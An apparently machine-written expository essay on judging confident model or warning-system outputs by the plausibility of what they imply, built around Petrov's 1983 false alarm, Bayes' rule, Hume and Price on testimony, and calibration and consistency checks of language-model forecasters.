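# Rejecting confident model outputs because the situation they imply is implausible

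## What a plausibility check is, and the missile alarm of 1983

A plausibility check is a test of what a model or warning system reports. The person checking considers what the world would have to be like for the report to be true, including what the people in it would be doing and why, and then judges how likely that is. If it is very unlikely, that is evidence of an error, even when the machine rates its own report as highly reliable. For example, drivers don't brake when their car's display shows a traffic light moving down a motorway. The best-known case, from the Soviet Union in 1983, is much more serious. People have retold it often and in different ways, so the details need sorting out.

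### The night of 26 September

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at Serpukhov-15, a secret control centre about 70 km from Moscow. His crew monitored Oko, a satellite system designed to detect the heat of missile engines over the United States. A siren went off and a red screen showed "launch". The computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". In the BBC interview *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled that the siren sounded again about a minute later for a second missile, then for a third, a fourth and a fifth, and that the alert changed from "launch" to "missile strike". He telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. After 23 minutes nothing had hit the Soviet Union, and he knew he had been right.

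Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Oko satellites flew on long elliptical orbits and viewed the missile fields from the side, along the edge of the Earth, while American satellites looked straight down. The side view was meant to make a missile five or ten miles up stand out against black space. The MIT analyst Geoffrey Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that it also made false alarms less likely, because light reflected from clouds or snow had to pass through a lot of air to reach the satellite.

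That night the precaution failed. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculated that when the siren sounded, a line from the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and on into space would have pointed at the sun. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction. Near the equinox, though, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that high cloud reflected sunlight like a mirror, with much less air above it to dim the reflection. As one cloud after another reflected the light, the computer counted more launches. Forden, Podvig and Postol call this explanation a guess, since they had to assume the clouds. The Soviet Union apparently then stationed a satellite over the Atlantic that could see the same missile fields from a second angle, which fits their explanation. Podvig (2002), in *History and the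 Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, mentions software that could not cope with reflections of the sun. The two explanations are compatible, since such software would have failed to discount sunlight reflected by the clouds.

### Output, score and scenario

An output is whatever a model or warning system reports. Oko's output that night was that five missiles had left an American base. A confidence score is the reliability a system assigns to its own output. Oko's was "highest", which Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes as a figure 3 on the console. A confidence score can differ from the chance that the output is true, and in this case Oko gave its highest score to a false output. Petrov told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checking. If all the levels examined the same infrared signal, a bright enough reflection could have passed them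 all.

The implied scenario is what would have to be true of the world if the output were true. Oko's output implied roughly that the United States had decided to start a nuclear war and, with about a thousand missiles ready to fire, had launched only five, one after another. A plausibility check means judging the output by how likely that scenario is, using knowledge that the system did not use to produce the output.

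Oko's computer used heat signatures to calculate the missile type, the course and the point of impact. The calculation did not include whether an American president would order such an attack. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes this as a general weakness of automation, which is often brittle and lacks the human ability to react to events in their broader context. Chatham House notes that programmers could write an expected number of missiles into the algorithm, but doubts that they could foresee everything else that might go wrong.

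Another advantage of a plausibility check is that it requires no knowledge of the system's inner workings. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people do not normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, and so cannot be certain that its assessment of a situation is correct. Horowitz and his co-authors add that an attacker can feed a neural network false data that it will misidentify with high confidence.

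### Petrov's reasons

A plausibility check can compare an output with three things: other outputs, the physical world, and the motives of the people in the scenario. Petrov had a reason of each kind to doubt the alarm, and one more that fits none of these categories.

The other outputs came mainly from radar. Soviet planners wanted two layers of early warning, with satellites to detect the launch and ground radars to detect the approaching warheads. Because the two rely on different physics, light that causes a false alarm on the satellites should not also cause one on the radars. Podvig (1994) calls such a pairing essential for avoiding false alarms, though the Soviet Union never finished the radar network and could not strictly require both layers to agree. On the night of the alarm the radars showed nothing, and Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) lists this among the reasons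 for Petrov's view.

The empty ground radar screens became strong evidence of a false alarm only after Petrov had made his decision. According to Lebedev (2004), in *The Man Who Saved the World Finally Recognized*, the satellites gave warning 15 minutes earlier than the ground radars could. Petrov decided sooner than that. According to Libak (2004), in *Nuclear War*, a long interview for a Danish newspaper, he and his crew had eight to ten minutes, and a Soviet general quoted by Lebedev says Petrov had informed every command post within about one minute. While he was deciding, the radar screens would have been empty whether or not the missiles were real.

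Chatham House, however, reports that Petrov checked readings from other Oko satellites and that they matched the alarm. If so, several outputs agreed and all of them were wrong. But this is hard to reconcile with the sunlight explanation. Podvig writes that the designers had several satellites watch the same area at once so that glare would be less likely to blind them all together.

A burning rocket leaves a trail. Petrov told Libak that he had often watched American launches, and that each appeared on the monitors as a bright funnel that grew longer and then vanished behind the curve of the Earth. This time his crew saw no funnel. He had also noticed, just before midnight, that the line between day and night lay across the United States as Cosmos 1382 came into position, and he thought the abrupt change of light might have upset the satellite's calculations. His guess was close to the truth.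 The missing trail was a better reason to doubt the alarm than the silent radar, because a real launch should have produced a trail almost at once. But the accounts conflict here too. Chatham House reports that bad weather prevented any visual check, in which case the empty monitor meant little.

Petrov's superiors had told him repeatedly that an American attack would be massive, so as to overwhelm the Soviet forces in a single strike, which five missiles could not do. Chatham House adds that he did not expect an attack to come from only one base. He also thought the Americans were militant but not suicidal. They had no national missile defence, he told Libak, and knew they would lose at least half their population if they attacked.

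His remaining reason was that Oko was new and unreliable. It had gone on combat duty only in 1982. Podvig counts 13 satellites launched between 1972 and 1979, of which seven worked for more than 100 days. The satellites also carried explosive charges that went off if contact with the ground was lost, and these destroyed 11 of the first 31. Petrov knew the system's weaknesses first-hand because he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. All this was a good reason for doubt, but it was unrelated to the implied scenario, since it would have counted just as much against a report of five hundred missiles.

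He told the BBC that the strength and clarity of the alert also made him suspicious, because he was not sure that a target could pass all the levels of checking under those circumstances. Chatham House quotes a similar remark, that in such conditions the system "technically could not give the highest degree of reliability". The high confidence score therefore gave him another reason to think that something had broken, when it should have reassured him.

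### How much the number five did

Forden quotes Petrov's best-known remark: "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." Physics Today reports that Petrov later called this his main reason. He told Libak that he was already thinking along these lines after the first alert: if the Americans sent only one missile, it was not a nuclear war.

The interviews do not all give it the same weight. In Libak's account, the missing trail made Petrov seriously doubt the computer, while in the BBC's it was the suspicious clarity of the alert. Petrov was recalling a few very bad minutes two or three decades later, so we shouldn't expect the interviews to show exactly how much each reason mattered.

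Petrov told the BBC, though, that he put the chances at 50-50 and was never absolutely sure that the alarm was false. If so, all his reasons together greatly lowered his confidence in an alert marked "highest", but only to even odds, and the number of missiles alone would have lowered it less.

The argument from numbers also depended on luck. The satellite reported five missiles because of how the clouds happened to lie over Montana. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have fired its own missiles by mistake if the glint had looked like hundreds of launches. That alarm would have been just as false, but it would have matched the attack Petrov was trained to expect. The number of missiles, his best-known reason for doubting the alarm, would then have been a reason to believe it.

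A nuclear war also might not begin with a barrage. Forden writes that in 1995 a single research rocket from Norway alarmed Russian radar crews because its path resembled that of a missile sent ahead to blind their radars. An attacker might have a reason to launch only one missile, or five. The expectation of a barrage was a good enough reason for Petrov to doubt a system that reported near-certainty, but I would not rely on it for more than that.

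### What he told his superiors

Accounts differ most over whether Petrov reported the alert. The BBC's article first says that he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, but later says that he telephoned headquarters about a malfunction. Forden writes that he refused to pass the alert on. Libak and Lebedev both write that he reported the alarm and called it false at the same time. This version seems the most likely, since the general also remembered it that way.

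Petrov may not have been able to keep the alert to himself. Forden, Podvig and Postol thought the warnings might have gone to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov remembered officers calling him for more information. In Libak's interview, the next command post had already received them. When Petrov called his superior there and stammered that this was insane, the man answered, "I can see it; take it easy; do your job." In Korducki's *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025), Podvig says without qualification that any launch alert moved up the chain automatically.

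Lebedev describes a red "START" button that, once Petrov pressed it, would have set off a counter-strike without further human involvement. Podvig told Korducki that nobody would have launched anything based on the alert. At most, the leadership would have issued a preliminary command, which made it possible to transmit a launch order, and it would have decided to fire only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Hendrickx, in *EKS*, a history of Russia's warning satellites, also thinks that someone else could well have called off the alarm. Podvig's account deserves more trust than Lebedev's because he has studied the Soviet command system for decades. Petrov was advising people who could already see the same alert, which took courage but probably did not decide by itself whether there would be a war.

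### Accept, reject or hold

Someone who receives an output can accept it, reject it, or hold, which means looking for more evidence before deciding. Petrov rejected the alarm. At even odds, holding might seem more natural, and if Podvig is right, the levels above him had to hold anyway because their procedures required further confirmation. But holding takes time, and Podvig notes that under a policy of launch on warning, where a country fires before the enemy's missiles land, there may be little or no time to recognise a false alarm, let alone correct it.

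A false alarm is an output that reports an event that is not happening, and Petrov became famous for catching one. The opposite mistake, a false rejection, is dismissing an output that was true. If the five missiles had been real, his telephone call would have been a false rejection, and most of his reasons would have sounded just as sensible when he gave them. He told the BBC he knew that nobody would be able to correct his mistake if he had made one.

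Soviet planners had in effect already decided that they could tolerate missing an attack this small. Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, finds that they built the system to detect a massive strike and did not think it necessary to detect an isolated launch. They were apparently confident that enough of their forces would survive a handful of missiles to retaliate.

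## How a confident alarm and an unlikely story are weighed

Petrov's 50-50 was a gut feeling, but the standard way to calculate such a figure is Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It starts from the chance of an attack before the siren went off, then adjusts that chance for the fact that an alarm sounded. The plausibility check is the final adjustment, which accounts for what the alarm reported.

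### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an attack are the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack, so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. P(E | H) is the probability of evidence E if hypothesis H is true.

The probability that an attack is under way and the evidence turns up is P(attack) × P(evidence | attack). The probability that there is no attack and the same evidence turns up anyway is P(no attack) × P(evidence | no attack). Dividing one by the other gives the odds of an attack once the evidence is in:

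odds after the evidence = [P(attack) / P(no attack)] × [P(evidence | attack) / P(evidence | no attack)]

The left-hand bracket is the prior odds, and the right-hand bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other.

An operator at a console has two pieces of evidence: there is an alarm, and the alarm has some particular content, such as five missiles from one base. The probability of both together is the probability of an alarm times the probability of that content given an alarm. So the likelihood ratio splits in two:

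odds of attack = prior odds × [P(alarm | attack) / P(alarm | no attack)] × [P(content | alarm, attack) / P(content | alarm, no attack)]

The middle factor describes how often the equipment detects a real attack and how often it gives a false alarm. The last factor is the plausibility check. Its numerator is the probability that a real attack would look like this, which depends on strategy and which Oko did not calculate. Its denominator is the probability that a false alarm would look like this. A ratio below 1 is evidence against an attack, and a ratio above 1 is evidence for one. Strange content is therefore evidence of error only when errors are more likely than real attacks to produce it.

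### An example with invented numbers

These figures are illustrative. On any one watch, the probability of an attack is 1 in a million and the probability of a false report is 1 in 1,000. The system detects 99% of attacks.

The likelihood ratio of an alarm is then 0.99 / 0.001, or 990, which makes this a good system. But the prior odds of an attack were 1 to about a million, and multiplying them by 990 raises them only to about 1 to 1,010, so about 0.1% of alarms signal a real attack. In a billion watches, for example, there would be about 1,000 attacks. The system would detect 990 of them and also raise about a million false alarms.

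People tend to miss this because they focus on the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the event is, an error known as base-rate neglect. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) warns astronomers about this error using an example in which 10 signals in a million come from extraterrestrials and an algorithm recognises 99.9% of them. If the algorithm also misclassified one in a thousand natural signals as artificial, it would flag about a thousand natural signals along with the ten from extraterrestrials.

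Suppose the same alarm sounds in a crisis, when the probability of an attack on a given watch has risen to 1 in 1,000. The satellite and computer are no more reliable than before, but an alarm would now be correct about 50% of the time. The content of the report can raise or lower that figure substantially.

| Report during the crisis | Probability of this content in a real attack | Probability of this content in a false alarm | Likelihood ratio of the content | Probability of attack |
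|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five missiles | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 2% |
| Five missiles, if a limited strike seems more likely | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 28% |
| Mass attack | 70% | 5% | 14 | 93% |

In the top row, knowing that the alarm reports five missiles lowers the probability of an attack from 50% to about 2%, without data from another sensor. The second row differs only in the assumed opinion about how the enemy might begin a war, and there the probability is 28%. Whether that is low enough to dismiss the alarm depends on the harm that could come from acting and from waiting.

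The content of a report matters much less on a quiet watch. A report of a mass attack would raise the probability of an attack from 0.1% to only about 1.4%, and a report of five missiles would lower it to about 1 in 50,000. An attack remains unlikely in either case because the base rate is so low. A plausibility check is most useful when other evidence leaves the answer open, as it does in a crisis.

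If five missiles really had a likelihood ratio of 0.02, Petrov's 50-50 estimate implies that he started from odds of 50 to 1 in favour of an attack, or about 98%, before he considered the number of missiles. Either he had found the alarm very convincing, or the number influenced him less than his famous remark suggests.

Real figures for such a calculation are hard to find. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, which discusses the warning system of the American nuclear forces, treats each probability as a degree of belief and cautions that the figures may be fuzzy because there may be little evidence to base them on. The figures for false alarms have more evidence behind them, since engineers can count false alarms and examine what the system reported each time. But the figures in the column for real attacks, which account for the difference between 2% and 28%, are guesses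 about strategy, because nobody has a record of how nuclear wars begin.

### Why the confidence score is a different number

Oko's "highest" looked like an answer to the question Petrov had to settle. It was really an answer to a narrower one: how well the signal matched a missile launch, assuming that the system was interpreting the signal correctly. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general formula. Let X be the event and A the proposition that the argument for it is sound, with ¬A meaning that it is not:

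P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Even a careful expert calculation gives only P(X | A), the probability of an event X if the argument A behind the calculation is sound. In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

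"Probing the Improbable" is about tiny risks from physics experiments, but its reasoning also applies to extremely high estimates, which doubt about the argument pulls down. Suppose the console shows a confident alarm of 99.9999%, but the operator thinks the signal is as likely to have come from something else as from a missile. A real attack is very unlikely to coincide with a false signal, so the probability of an attack is about 50%, however many more nines are added to the score.

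The operator also has to judge P(A) after the alarm has sounded, which is easy to get wrong because a system with a good general record can still give almost nothing but false alarms. In the example above, the system works properly on 999 watches out of 1,000, yet on a quiet watch about 999 in every 1,000 alarms are caused by a fault.

Ord and colleagues write that an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. If Forden's explanation of the 1983 alarm is right, the theory that satellites can detect the heat of missile engines was sound, but the model was wrong because it did not allow for such bright reflections of sunlight. The designers of Castle Bravo, a 1954 nuclear test, also had a faulty model. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because the model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

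Such failures are common enough to make very small or very large probability estimates unreliable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also examine a safety analysis of a particle collider at Brookhaven. The analysis took around 30 steps to conclude that the yearly risk of disaster was below two in a billion. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk being estimated. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed a gap in the argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. An estimate that small is of little use unless the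 chance of a mistake in deriving it is comparably small.

The formula also applies to plausibility checks, which can be no stronger than the operator's reasons for finding a report absurd. "Nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles" is an argument that might be unsound. Suppose an operator who believes it thinks a real attack would have a 1% chance of producing such a report, but allows a one in ten chance that this view is wrong and the figure should be 20%. The average is 2.9%, which raises the probability of an attack in the crisis example from 2% to about 5%.

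### What a second source adds

Ord and colleagues think that the doubt never disappears, but that a second, independent argument reduces it. The same holds for witnesses and sensors. In *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), the philosopher of science Earman works through the computing pioneer Charles Babbage's claim that enough independent witnesses can make any event credible, provided it had some chance of happening. If each witness reports the event with probability p when it happens and q when it doesn't, then N independent witnesses who all report the event multiply its prior odds by (p/q)^N. Even if each witness gave a false report more often than not, every additional one who reported the event would still raise the odds, as long as p is greater than q.

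In the invented example, a report of an attack from a radar as good as the satellite would multiply the odds by another 990. With both systems reporting an attack, the probability of one would still be only about 50% on a quiet watch, but 99.9% in the crisis.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is valid only if the sources fail independently. Passing Oko's 28 or 29 levels of checking would have been strong evidence of an attack if each level had tested something different. If they all relied on the same infrared signal, the later levels had likelihood ratios close to 1. Five alerts from one cause give little more evidence of an attack than one alert.

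### Calibration

Some confidence scores are meant to be probabilities. A system is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the outputs it marks 90% are right. Researchers have extensively tested the calibration of language models, which will give a percentage when asked.

A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability that an answer is right and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A perfect score is zero. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% each time scores 0.1875. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, and five did worse than this guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. It gave nearly all its answers a confidence either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

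Five models did worse than random guessing, though several of them were reasonably accurate. This is better evidence that accuracy does not ensure good calibration than the result the paper emphasises, which is that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Those two models have the same Brier score to three decimal places, 0.103, and the Brier score itself partly reflects accuracy.

Calibration also varies with the task. Three studies from the second half of 2026 tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

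- In spotting AI-generated portraits, its average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). Some models from a month earlier were overconfident by as much as 29 points.
- In answering questions from evidence, it was about 98% confident and right about 82% of the time, according to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026).
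- On open problems in geometry, the Ultra version gave itself a 61.7% chance of success on average and solved 10.3%, or 9 of 87, as Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, report.

The last gap probably overstates the general problem. The model picked the problems itself and kept only those it gave at least an even chance, which tends to select problems whose chances it had overestimated. Still, anyone who had checked the model on portraits and then trusted its percentages on geometry would have been badly misled. The problem is worse for a warning system, because engineers cannot check its scores against real nuclear attacks.

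A badly calibrated score can still carry information. Khaitan and colleagues found that in random pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, the model had given the solved one the higher score about 71% of the time. It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. So a "highest" rating on the console may be a reason to take an alarm more seriously than a "medium" one, even if the alarm is still far from certain.

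### The base rate inside a score

Even a perfectly calibrated score becomes miscalibrated when the event becomes rarer or more common, a change statisticians call prevalence shift. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) defines it as a change in how often each class occurs while the evidence each class produces stays the same. For example, missiles may look just as they did in testing but be far less common.

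A classifier's scores reflect the base rate of its training data. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), which deals with medical predictions, shows that the likelihood part of a score carries over from one setting to another, so only the prior needs replacing. *MASH-Bench* (2026) gives the usual correction, which multiplies each class's score by its new base rate, divides by the old one, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

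Suppose engineers train a launch detector on data in which half the examples are launches, and it gives a signal a score of 99%. That score is equivalent to odds of 99 to 1, and because the training odds were even, the likelihood ratio is also 99. If launches occur on only one watch in a million, a signal with this score comes from a launch about once in 10,000 times. The 99% is correct for the training data, but it doesn't account for how rare launches are in use.

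A language model has a base rate even for a task it wasn't trained on. *Typed Decision Models* calls this the model's implicit prior and estimates it by averaging the model's predictions over a set of examples. Nobody chose this prior, and it may have little to do with how common the event is.

Correcting for the base rate cannot help a model whose scores do not distinguish one class from another. *MASH-Bench* tested classifiers of mass-shooting risk, which failed completely on one source of data. Their scores on that source did not separate the classes, so even when the researchers applied the correction with the source's true base rates, the classifiers did not identify a single case in the highest risk class.

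### Hume on reports of unlikely events

Hume discusses a version of this problem in the chapter on miracles in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He considers a reliable witness who reports something that goes against all experience, and quotes a Roman saying, "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato." We trust witnesses because we have usually found them truthful, but we also know from experience that the dead do not come back to life. Hume thought that we must weigh these two bodies of experience against each other, and that the more unusual the event, the less the testimony is worth.

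Hume's rule is that no testimony establishes a miracle unless its falsehood would be "more miraculous, than the fact, which it endeavours to establish". By this rule, Petrov should have believed his console's report of an attack only if a false report would have been even stranger than an American president starting a nuclear war with five missiles. The report was false because of sunlight reflecting off clouds, which is less strange than such an attack.

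The rule works for a simple yes-or-no test. In *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"*, Millican (2024) considers a genetic condition that affects one person in a million and a test that is right 99.9% of the time. A false result is far more likely than the disease, so Hume would disbelieve a positive test. He would be right, because only about 1 in 1,002 positives is genuine. Millican credits Hume with implicitly identifying base-rate neglect.

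Hume also gives an awkward example, an Indian prince who refused to believe in frost. Hume says the prince "reasoned justly", although he was wrong. The prince had never seen water freeze, but he had never seen a cold country either, so his experience was little guide to what happens in one. Hume therefore calls freezing extraordinary rather than miraculous, and says it takes strong testimony to make it credible. People who judge how a nuclear war would begin are in much the same position, since none of them has seen one.

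### Price and the lottery

Richard Price, the minister who had Bayes' work published after Bayes died, thought Hume had made a basic error. In a dissertation that Earman reprints, Price imagines a newspaper that is right two times in three and prints nine unusual stories, such as a death by lightning or a birth of triplets. Each event is less likely than a mistake by the newspaper. Hume's rule would reject all nine stories, although by assumption six are true.

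In Millican's version of the lottery objection to Hume's rule, a newspaper prints the winning number of a 1,000-ticket lottery correctly 99% of the time. The newspaper reports that ticket 718 has won. The chance of a misprint was 1%, ten times the chance that 718 would win, so under Hume's rule the ticket's holder should not believe the report, though the holder obviously should. People accept reports of very improbable events every day, since almost any sufficiently detailed piece of news describes one. If Petrov had rejected the alarm only because an attack was improbable, his reasoning would have been no better than refusing to believe the lottery result.

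Price concluded that "improbabilities as such do not lessen the capacity of testimony to report truth". He thought that if a witness is right nine times in ten, the odds are nine to one that whatever he reports is true, however unlikely it was beforehand. This goes too far in the other direction. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed why with two examples, both involving a witness who gives a false report one time in ten.

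In one example, somebody draws a number from an urn containing 1,000 numbers and the witness announces 79. The report is 90% likely to be true, as Price would say. In the other, the urn holds 999 black balls and one white ball, and the witness announces white. The prior probability of drawing the white ball is also 1 in 1,000 and the witness is equally honest, but the report is less than 1% likely to be true.

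### How likely an error is to produce this exact report

The two cases differ in how many false reports are possible. A witness who misreports the number could name any of 999 numbers, so is very unlikely to name 79. The ball is almost always black, and with only two colours, a witness who misreports a black ball can only say "white". In Millican's lottery, the chance that the paper wrongly prints 718 is 99.9% × 1% × 1/999, or 0.001%. The chance that 718 wins and the paper prints it correctly is 0.099%, which is 99 times as high, so the ticket holder should be 99% confident that 718 won.

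Millican accordingly revises Hume's rule to say that testimony can make an unlikely event more probable than not only if, supposing the event did not happen, a false report of that particular event would be less probable than the event itself. In the invented crisis, a false report of five missiles has a probability of 1 in 1,000 × 50%, or 0.05%, while a real attack with five missiles has a probability of 1 in 1,000 × 1%, or 0.001%, so the report fails the test. For a mass attack, the false report has a probability of 0.005% and the real event 0.07%, so the report passes.

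This answers the lottery objection to Petrov. The report of five missiles was a reason for doubt because sunlight glinting off a few clouds could easily cause a false report of a handful of launches, whereas a real attack probably would not involve so few. If false reports were spread evenly over thousands of possible attacks, a report of any particular attack would be about as believable as the report of ticket 718.

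An operator therefore also needs to know how the system fails, as well as how enemies behave. The 5% chance that a false alarm looks like a mass attack is as much a guess as anything else in the example, and the American false alarm of 1979 did look like a mass attack. If the chance were 35%, a report of a mass attack in the crisis would be correct about 66% of the time instead of 93%.

Price noticed that some false reports are more likely than others. People would readily believe that number 1500 came first out of a lottery, he wrote, but would hesitate if they heard that it was number 1, although the two results are equally likely. Someone inventing a result to surprise people would be more likely to choose 1. He also imagined a group that had bet on a particular number. They would doubt a man who reported that number if he knew of the bet, but would believe a stranger who didn't. Laplace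 calculated that if the witness who announces 79 has a stake in that number, and would pick it one time in nine when lying, the probability that the report is true falls from 90% to 7.5%.

A hostile state or hacker who feeds false data to a warning system is a witness with a stake of this kind. A false alarm caused by sunlight would show a convincing number of missiles only by chance, but a forger who wanted the alarm believed would make it look like the attack the operators expect. The content would then be about as probable in a forgery as in a real attack, so its likelihood ratio would be close to 1. In the crisis example, an operator who knew that any false alarm would be such a forgery would be back at 50%, however plausible the report looked.

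## Checking a model's outputs against one another

A consistency check tests whether several outputs can all be true together. If they can't, at least one of them is wrong, and the person checking can be certain of this without knowing what is true. Weighing an alarm by Bayes' rule, by contrast, requires information that nobody has, such as what a real attack would look like.

### A bet that cannot lose

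Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. A forecaster who means these numbers should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Someone who sells the forecaster both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1, because exactly one ticket will win, and so keeps 20 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call this a Dutch book.

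The seller's profit is a rough measure of the contradiction, but it depends only on the size of the gap. A forecaster who gives 50% and 60% is ten points away from a total of 100%, and so is one who gives 89% and 1%. The second forecaster's mistake is worse, because with 89% for one outcome, the other should have been 11%, eleven times the 1% given.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore use a market with a different payment rule. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ receives log(p′/p) dollars if the event happens and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, and a negative figure is a loss. The score for a contradiction is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee. If the forecaster gives the event probability a and its negation probability b, this is:

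guaranteed profit = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

When a and b are both 0.6, the trader's best move is to push both prices down to 0.5. The trader then loses 18.2 cents on the outcome that happens and gains 22.3 cents on the other, a sure profit of about 4 cents. The profit is about 1 cent for 0.5 and 0.6, and nearly 6 cents for 0.89 and 0.01. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least 1 cent. They allow some tolerance because an election model that gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next still has some value.

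### Testing models that play better than people

Consistency checks are most useful when nobody can tell whether an individual answer is correct. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes their general form as a rule that if the inputs satisfy a relation P, the correct answers must satisfy a relation Q. If the inputs satisfy P but the model's outputs violate Q, at least one of the outputs is wrong. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

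Researchers checked the outputs of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, against one another. The program rates a position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The researchers took 400,000 positions from a database and changed them in ways that should not affect the rating, such as swapping White's and Black's positions or playing the only legal move. They also rotated and reflected 200,000 positions without pawns, where the board's orientation makes no difference.

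Leela was consistent most of the time. Its rating moved by more than 0.25 in 0.01% of positions when the players swapped sides, in 0.05% when it played the only legal move, and in 0.6% when the board was turned. But some failures were large. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move. After Black made that move, Leela's estimate fell to zero, because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

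Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered positions to make the inconsistency worse, found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. A low failure rate on random inputs is therefore weak evidence about inputs an opponent has chosen.

Fluri and colleagues also asked two OpenAI models for forecasts. The table shows how often the answers broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the last column, they prompted GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together.

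| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, answering the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Forecasts of records and running totals move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

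Both models are long out of date, but the last column is still relevant because the prompt nearly eliminated the contradictions it targeted while the other two rates went up. A developer who trains a model to pass one check could make it look more reliable without making it more coherent.

The method also works on decisions that have no agreed right answer. The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then changed the suspects' criminal records and had it decide again. In 78 cases the model refused bail on the original record but granted it when the record was made worse. At least one of the two decisions in each of these cases must be wrong, even if lawyers could disagree about whether the suspect deserved bail.

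### Do contradictions predict errors?

A contradiction proves there is an error, but the error might be small. Paleka and colleagues tested whether forecasters that contradict themselves more are also less accurate. They took 242 questions from prediction websites and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles, all with known answers. From these they built groups of logically related questions, asked the forecasters each question separately, and applied ten consistency checks to the answers.

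The most informative check concerned conditional probabilities. The chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, must equal the chance of both. For example, a forecaster that gives a border clash a 10% chance, and war a 20% chance if there is a clash, must give both a 2% chance. Forecasters that broke this rule more tended to be less accurate. Violations correlated with the Brier score, which is higher for worse forecasts, at 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions.

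The negation check, which catches a forecaster that gives 60% to both an event and its negation, did much worse. Its correlation was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters with more contradictions were, if anything, more accurate. One possible reason is that a forecaster can easily pass the check without being accurate, for example by answering 50% to every question.

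Some of the correlation arises because better models tend to be better at everything. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general exam for language models, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores. The conditional check's correlation is clearly higher than these, but the negation check's is not. The sample was also small, with eight underlying models.

### Deciding which forecast to change

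Newer models still contradict themselves. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) separately asked GPT-5.1, with web search, for the probabilities of an event and its negation, which should add up to 100%. The average squared error of the sum was 0.047, equivalent to missing 100% by about 22 percentage points.

The result depends heavily on the test. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models did very well on two simple rules, one of which is that bitcoin cannot be more likely to pass $220,000 than $200,000. Both outcomes were part of a single forecasting event, so the models may have been able to compare them, whereas GPT-5.1 answered each question separately. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a small model to forecast reduced its violations by 15% on the arbitrage measure but made it worse on negation.

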